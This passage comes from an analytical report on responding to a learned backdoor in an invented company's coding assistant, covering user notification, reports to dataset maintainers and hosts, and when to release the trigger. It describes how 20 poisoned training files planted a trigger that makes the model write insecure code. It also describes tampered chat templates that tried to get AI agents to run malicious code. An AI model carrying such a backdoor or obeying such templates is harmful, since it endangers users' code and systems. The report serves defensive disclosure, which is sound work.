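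### Everyone exposed, or only those confirmed

The Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR don't settle whether the company should notify the 5 million accounts that versions 6 and 7 served or only the 630 users whose stored answers contain the flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform "impacted users" and, where appropriate, all users. The GDPR's notification duty concerns the people whose data a breach affected.

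One argument for notifying only the 630 is that the company knows the notice is true for them. If it notifies all 5 million accounts, about 4,300 will get the message for each of the estimated 1,170 users who received the payload. If one recipient in ten spent 15 minutes checking, that would take 125,000 hours, or more than 100 hours for each user who received the payload. Many people will find nothing and may ignore the next warning, though how many is a guess. Others will find unsafe code unrelated to the backdoor. If a checking program wrongly flagged one account in a thousand, 5 million checks would produce 5,000 false alarms, about four times the number of real cases.

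However, notifying only the 630 would miss about 540 of the estimated 1,170, or 46%. At the higher figure of 5,370, it would miss 88%, most of them customers without text logs. It would be unreasonable for these customers to miss the warning because they paid for more privacy.

Dividing the accounts by what the company knows about them makes the decision easier. These figures use the central estimate.

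| Group | Accounts | Triggered users expected | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed from stored answers | 630 | 630 | All |
| Others with text logs | About 3 million | 70 | 1 in 43,000 |
| No text logs | 2 million | 470 | 1 in 4,300 |

Writing to the confirmed users and everyone without text logs would reach 94% of the expected victims with about 40% of the messages. If the trigger was ten times as common among users without logs, the same messages would reach 99%. The remaining 3 million users face a very low risk from the known string, but the company cannot rule out a variant of it that its search missed. A short notice in the product and on a public page would give these users the dates without asking all of them to stop work.

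When a backdoor produces unsafe code, everyone exposed should hear about the incident, but only some should get an urgent request to act. Cursor could contact everyone who had the tampered extension because there were few of them and nearly all had run the payload. With 5 million accounts and a rare trigger, sending everyone the same message would either alarm people needlessly or fail to alarm those in danger.

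If the payload sends out conversations, network records may show every transfer and the account it came from, even for customers whose text the company never stored. If those records are complete and an intruder could not have altered them, the company can identify nearly all the victims and has less reason to urgently notify everyone else. If the records are missing, it should treat any users it cannot rule out as potentially affected.

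### What a useful notice contains

Under the GDPR, a notice to people whose data has leaked must at least describe, in clear and plain language, the breach, its likely consequences and the measures the company has taken or proposes, and name a contact. Sorena notes that the reports due under the Cyber Resilience Act include measures that users can take. A notice about unsafe code should meet the same standard even where the law doesn't require it.

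Users need the exposure window and the affected versions in a form they can compare with their own records. They also need to know whether the company found the payload in their answers, found nothing in complete logs, or had no logs to search. "We have no evidence that you were affected" could mean either of the last two, so it would falsely reassure the 2 million.

The instructions in a notice should depend on what the backdoor did. If it produced unsafe code, the notice should identify the flaw and explain how to find and replace the code, including in copies that colleagues made. If it leaked conversations, the notice should tell users to change any passwords and keys they pasted into the assistant. Telling users to update the extension is not enough in either case.

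A precise description of the flaw also helps attackers, who could search public code for it. The company can reduce that risk by privately sending confirmed users the exact lines a day or so before it publishes the details. It can give others a program that checks their files on their own machines, though a determined attacker could work out what the program looks for. The company can leave the trigger out of the notice.

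CoSAI recommends preparing communication templates and getting them approved before an incident. Translators should work from the same approved text, and one person should check that every language lists the same versions. Cursor's English and Japanese notices listed different ones. The company should also post the notice inside the assistant and on its website, because criminals may send fake warnings with a malicious "checking tool" attached.

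For a customer without text logs, the invented company's notice might read as follows:

> Between [date and time] and [date and time], versions 6 and 7 of our coding assistant could insert a security flaw into code. We estimate that about 1,170 of our 5 million accounts received code with this flaw. We do not keep the text of your conversations, so we cannot tell whether yours is one of them. Please run the checking program on our website on any code the assistant wrote for you in this period, starting with code that is open to the internet. If it finds the flaw, please replace the code and check your server records for intrusions. We have withdrawn both versions, but that does not repair code you already have. We will update this notice on Friday. You can reach our response team at any hour through the help page in your account.

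## Rules and observed cases on reporting to upstream developers and model hosts

The invented company's notice to users didn't mention the public dataset that brought the backdoor into version 6. Other companies may have trained on the same 20 files, and their users will keep receiving unsafe code until those companies find out. To warn the other companies, the invented company has to go through the people who maintain and host the dataset.

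The published cases of reports to upstream developers and model hosts all involve malicious files or tampered chat templates, not learned backdoors, so reporting would probably be slower and harder for the invented company than it was in those cases.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

The maintainer of the dataset can remove the 20 files, identify the account that contributed them and check its other contributions. The host can disable the dataset, preserve its upload history and look for identical copies under other names. It may also have download records, which could help identify other companies at risk. The developer of the base model can check whether it used the dataset in pre-training. Organisations that trained their own models on the data are not suppliers to the invented company, but they have the most to do, because they must test their models, roll them back and search their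 own logs.

The maintainer is the obvious first contact unless the maintainer planted the files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models that the security company JFrog found on Hugging Face, which stole passwords and keys. The attacker's own account had published them, so a private report to the developer would only have tipped off the attacker. If an outside contributor added the 20 files, the maintainer is probably a victim and can help. If the maintainer's account uploaded them, the company should report to the host first.

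Before contacting anyone, the invented company should save the exact revision of the dataset it used, because a takedown can remove the evidence. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) covers two malicious models that Hugging Face deleted after the security firm ReversingLabs reported them. Help Net Security had to rely on screenshots of the deleted repositories to judge that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. The company should ask the host to keep the upload history and download records even after disabling the dataset.

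### Legal duty and professional practice

From 11 December 2027, Article 13(6) of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, including when the component is open source. A manufacturer that has written a fix must share it as well. The duty to report to authorities starts 15 months earlier. Article 13(6) will cover products already on the market by 11 December 2027 only if their makers substantially modify them later. In December 2026, it does not yet require the invented company to tell anyone upstream.

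Even after that date, the article may not cover a learned backdoor. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an information system, and software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. A chat template contains code, so it should qualify. Weights are numbers that code uses, so it is arguable whether they qualify. The dataset is the least likely to qualify, because the company trained on it but did not build it into the product. Reporting is still worthwhile in all three cases, because it takes little effort and could protect many people.

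Professional practice goes further than the law requires. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, has guidelines for flaws that affect several organisations. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw.

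These practices come from software, where a supplier issues a patch and its customers install it. But deleting 20 files from a dataset doesn't repair models that have already trained on them, so each affected operator has to roll back or retrain. If an embargo lasted until everyone had retrained, it could last months. Rollbacks are much faster. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic needed up to two weeks to deploy one fix on every platform. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable starting point for an embargo on publishing the trigger, although some operators will have no clean version to return to.

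CoSAI advises companies to set disclosure periods in advance for compromises of the model supply chain. The incident commander then doesn't have to negotiate one from scratch while the service is down.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three measures designed for AI: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the developers it might concern. Of these, the centre would help the invented company most, because the company does not know who else used the dataset. The paper is a proposal and has no record of how quickly such a centre would reach people.

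A shared identifier for the backdoor would also help. Publicly known software flaws get CVE numbers, and deliberate backdoors can have them too. The backdoor hidden in the compression software XZ Utils in 2024 is CVE-2024-3094, which covers versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. This works because security scanners can look up XZ Utils by name and version. A public model may have hundreds of fine-tuned or compressed descendants under other names, and a scanner searching for the original name would miss them. The invented company could reasonably seek a CVE number for versions 6 and 7 of its extension. For the dataset, file hashes would be more useful.

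### What a good report contains

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is a useful example of a report on malicious files. HiddenLayer, a security company, had found a fake copy of an OpenAI model that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The report listed the files' hashes, six related repositories under another account, the network addresses involved and the traces an infected computer might show. Its advice to users included wiping the computer and changing every password stored on it.

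A report on a learned backdoor needs some different evidence. The invented company's report could contain the following.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The dataset's exact revision and the hashes of the 20 files |
| Affected models | Versions 6 and 7, with their dates of service |
| Behaviour | The trigger, its known variants and the flaw it puts into code |
| Test results | Unsafe code for about 180 of 200 prompts with the string and 20 of 200 without it |
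| Link to the source | Results from two test models, trained with and without the 20 files |
| Reproduction | A test script and a small backdoored model, shared privately |
| Known derivatives | Models trained on answers from version 6 or 7, and other datasets that include this one |
| Limits | Other triggers are possible, and nobody has proved the base model clean |
| Plans | The dates on which the company will warn users and publish the trigger |

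The company should put the most work into the reproduction. It will not want to hand over version 7, which contains its private training, and it built its two test models from version 5. It should repeat that experiment on the public base model, so that the maintainer and the host can check the result without the company's weights. If the new test model behaves like version 7, very few prompts are needed to show the string's effect. Suppose the model writes unsafe code for 9 of 10 prompts with the string and 1 of 10 without it. If the string had no effect, a split at least this uneven toward the prompts with the string would occur less than once in 1,800 times.

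That test model contains a new copy of the backdoor, so the invented company should share the model only through restricted storage and delete it when the recipients have finished. The company could instead publish everything, as Cohere did, but that would give strangers a working trigger.

The report should make clear that hashes identify only exact copies, so an attacker can defeat them by changing the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a campaign that produced a new version of its malicious app roughly every 15 minutes to evade detection by hash. A hash search would find the invented company's 20 files in an unaltered copy of the dataset, but not after somebody reformatted the code, and it could never find a model trained on them.

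The company should also avoid accusing anyone wrongly, so its report should include only the 20 files with the shared string, not the other 40 that the tracing tool flagged. In a public Hugging Face thread, *Illegal or restricted content*, someone reported a suspicious file, then apologised when its owner explained that it was a labelled demonstration of a software bug. The company should send its report to the host's security team rather than post it in a public thread, where anyone could read the trigger.

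### How hosts have responded

Hugging Face has usually acted within days when shown a specific malicious file or page, but it planned no immediate change after a report about how its site displayed chat templates. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) recounts that Pillar Security, Fogel's employer, reported the risk of tampered templates to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025 and warned that the template on a model's web page might not match the one in the downloaded file. Hugging Face asked for more information, then replied on 13 June that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio, which makes software for running models on a personal computer, replied on the day it received the report, saying that users were responsible for choosing models they trust.

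Pillar Security (2025) called this an accountability gap. The company sells a product that detects such templates, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the risk turned out to be real. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that the security project malspark had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. According to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), two contained a Windows trojan, and the templates in all five tried to get a user or an AI agent to run malicious code.

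Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this rate does not measure how common learned backdoors are. The malspark scan checked for suspicious templates and for extra data at the end of model files. It did not run the models, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

Accounts of the takedown conflict, and its exact date remains uncertain. ThreatRoundup reported that all five repositories were still online on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them after 2,428 downloads. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, dates the full removal to 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. The figure of 2,428 was malspark's count on 27 November and is unlikely to be the final total, because Faisal reported that it was still rising when malspark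 published. An operator who needs to know when an upstream file became unavailable should ask the host for its records instead of relying on news reports.

The table compares the response times, including one for phishing pages described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. The security company Aikido found the pages and reported them to Hugging Face the same day.

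| Case | Start | Hugging Face's response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-template weakness (Pillar) | Reported 6 June 2025 | Not classed as a vulnerability | 7 days |
| Fake OpenAI model (HiddenLayer) | Found 7 May 2026 | Repository removed | Within a day |
| 42 phishing pages (Aikido) | Reported 16 October 2026 | All offline by 29 October | 13 days at most |
| Models that stole passwords and keys (JFrog) | Published 24 November 2026 | All 13 repositories disabled | Same day |
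| Trojan and tampered templates (malspark) | Findings published 27 November 2026 | All five repositories disabled | 1 or 2 days |

These times may be shorter than usual, because security companies made the discoveries and they know how to document malware and whom to contact. The harm was also obvious. HiddenLayer says Hugging Face confirmed that the fake model broke its terms of service. A dataset with 20 pieces of insecure code breaks no obvious rule. The host might reasonably ask for proof that someone planted the files, and the invented company can prove only that they cause the behaviour. The company should ask the host for a step that doesn't require proof of intent, such as suspending downloads while the maintainer investigates.

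A report can lead a host to improve its defences as well as remove a file. After ReversingLabs reported the two malicious models, Hugging Face improved the scanner that had failed to flag them. If a report describes a learned backdoor, the host could at least search other datasets for the 20 files and the trigger string.

### What a takedown leaves behind

Disabling a repository stops new downloads only from that host. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found on 29 November that all five malspark repositories were disabled on Hugging Face, but a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another model host. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file, and its Ollama page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick also noted that anyone who had already downloaded a model still had the file.

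The company must therefore report to every host where it finds a copy, and some hosts may act faster than others. JFrog told Hugging Face and GitHub about a campaign that used fake game-cheat pages to spread malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that Hugging Face had disabled the pages it hosted while GitHub was still investigating.

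An attacker can also come back. In the Android case, Hugging Face quickly removed the malicious files, but the operation moved to another link. The attacker in JFrog's case renamed the account and published a second harmful model about five hours after the first, and Hugging Face's checks did not flag it. If somebody added the 20 files deliberately, the maintainer should watch for similar contributions under other names.

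### What download counts can show

The company will want to know how many others are at risk, and the download counter on the dataset's page is probably the only public figure it will find. Such counters can be misleading. The one for the fake OpenAI model reached about 244,000 in under 18 hours, or more than 200 downloads a minute, and HiddenLayer considered the number almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Someone who automates likes could easily automate downloads too, although the likes do not prove that the downloads were fake.

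The Hacker News (2026) reported the suspicion. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, instead presented the download count as "more than 240,000 computers" that had received the malware. Even a genuine download would have infected a computer only if somebody ran the program on Windows.

The count from malspark is smaller and has no obvious sign of inflation, but it also doesn't measure the number of victims, although the title of Düzgün's report suggests it does. The two models with the trojan account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup explains that copies downloaded before 26 November lacked the altered template, and that later copies did harm only if the user pasted a command from the model into Windows. In this report's terms, most of those people may have been exposed without being triggered. Ollama's 173 downloads are counted separately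 and may include some of the same people.

JFrog had better evidence because the malicious code in its case sent stolen data to repositories that the attacker controlled, and JFrog found no real victim's data there. The only leaked secrets belonged to the attacker's own AI agent, which had tested the code on itself. The equivalent for an operator would be a record of what the payload did, such as the operator's logs of the model's answers.

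A download count can also greatly underestimate harm. The invented company may have downloaded the dataset only once, and that download led to 5 million exposed accounts. A dataset with only 100 downloads could have reached more people than the fake OpenAI model did. The company should therefore ask the host to name the organisations that downloaded the affected revision, if the host's privacy rules allow it, or to pass on a warning. A public notice may be the only way to reach people who downloaded it without an account.

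### Publishing the trigger or withholding it

Other operators who know the trigger can test their models in minutes and search their logs for affected users. Those who don't can still roll back to a version that was not trained on the dataset, but they cannot easily identify which users received unsafe code. Some will also hesitate to withdraw a profitable model based only on a competitor's claim.

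Withholding information about a backdoor can harm users at other companies. In the invented case, about 1,170 users received the payload over 21 days, or roughly 56 a day. If another company of the same size has the same backdoor and its users meet the trigger equally often, a two-week delay in telling it means that about 780 more users receive unsafe code.

The danger of publishing the trigger depends on the payload. This trigger produces unsafe code, so people would gain little from typing it into their own assistant, but they could put it where another person's assistant will read it, such as in a shared project. If the payload made a model ignore its safety rules, anyone could use the trigger directly, and the argument for withholding it would be much stronger. Whoever planted the backdoor already knows the trigger, so withholding it only keeps it from other people.

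Withholding the trigger will not keep it from attackers for long. When the maintainer publishes a corrected dataset, anyone with an old copy can compare the two, find the 20 missing files and see the string they share. Anyone who has the dataset can also identify those files from their hashes. If the host disables the dataset first, fewer people can make the comparison, but the host cannot remove copies that people already have. The company should assume that a capable attacker could recover the trigger within days of learning the dataset's name.

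Another option is to publish a hash of the trigger along with the trigger's length. Other operators could then hash every stretch of text of that length in their logs and look for a match without knowing the trigger beforehand. This would find only exact matches, and an attacker could discover a short or ordinary phrase by hashing many guesses. The hash is a useful supplement if the trigger is long and random.

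A staged release gets most of the benefit of both choices. The first stage names the dataset because other operators need its name to stop the harm. They need the trigger mainly to confirm the fault and count the people affected, and operators who identify themselves can receive it privately. The invented company might follow this schedule after the engineer's discovery on Monday.

| Time | Recipients | Information |
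|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | The authorities | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Tuesday | The company's users | Dates, versions, the type of flaw and how to check for it |
| Wednesday | The host, the maintainer and the base-model developer | The full report, including the trigger |
| From Wednesday | Other operators known to have used the dataset | The same report, in confidence |
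| When the host disables the dataset, or a week later at most | The public | The dataset's name and revision, and the hashes of the 20 files |
| Two weeks after the full report | The public | The trigger, its variants and the test results |

The last date should be earlier if the trigger appears in public or somebody starts using it. It could be a few days later if a large operator has confirmed the backdoor and needs time to finish its rollback. An open-ended delay would be hard to defend, because operators outside the private group could not count how many of their users were harmed.

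### When an embargo conflicts with the duty to warn users

Suppose the maintainer asks the company to say nothing for 45 days. The company's users could find and replace the unsafe code immediately if they were warned. If 1,170 people kept using it for those 45 days because nobody warned them, that would add up to more than 52,000 person-days of avoidable exposure. The same request might be fair for ordinary software, since users can do little before there is a patch.

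A private embargo does not extend the company's legal deadlines for telling authorities and users. To allow for coordinated disclosure, the Cyber Resilience Act lets the national response team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries' teams for as long as is strictly necessary. The company should still send its early warning on time, mention the embargo in it, and ask for that delay.

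The company can usually warn its users without breaking a short embargo by leaving the trigger and the dataset's name out of the notice.

This does not remove the conflict entirely. An attacker who reads the notice and searches public code for the flaw may also find code that another company's assistant wrote. That company's users have had no warning, and their assistant may still be producing more flawed code. A private notice to other operators a few hours before the public one would help, but the company will not know every operator.

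In that situation, the company can defensibly delay for hours to reach known operators, but it should then warn its own users and tell the maintainer that it is doing so. The argument for waiting a little longer is reasonable, especially if the other operators serve many more people, but the company can only guess at that number, while it knows that its own users have unsafe code and has a direct duty to them. Silence also leaves the other operators' users exposed to whoever planted the backdoor, who already knows what to look for.

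The published cases offer some support for publishing quickly. HiddenLayer issued the first version of its advisory while the fake model was still online, and malspark published while all five repositories were available. Their warnings told attackers little that was new, since the attackers had made the dangerous files themselves. Pillar, which described a weakness that others could copy, waited 33 days after its first report to publish. The invented company's notice to users resembles the first two cases and its trigger resembles the third, so the company should not publish both on the same date.
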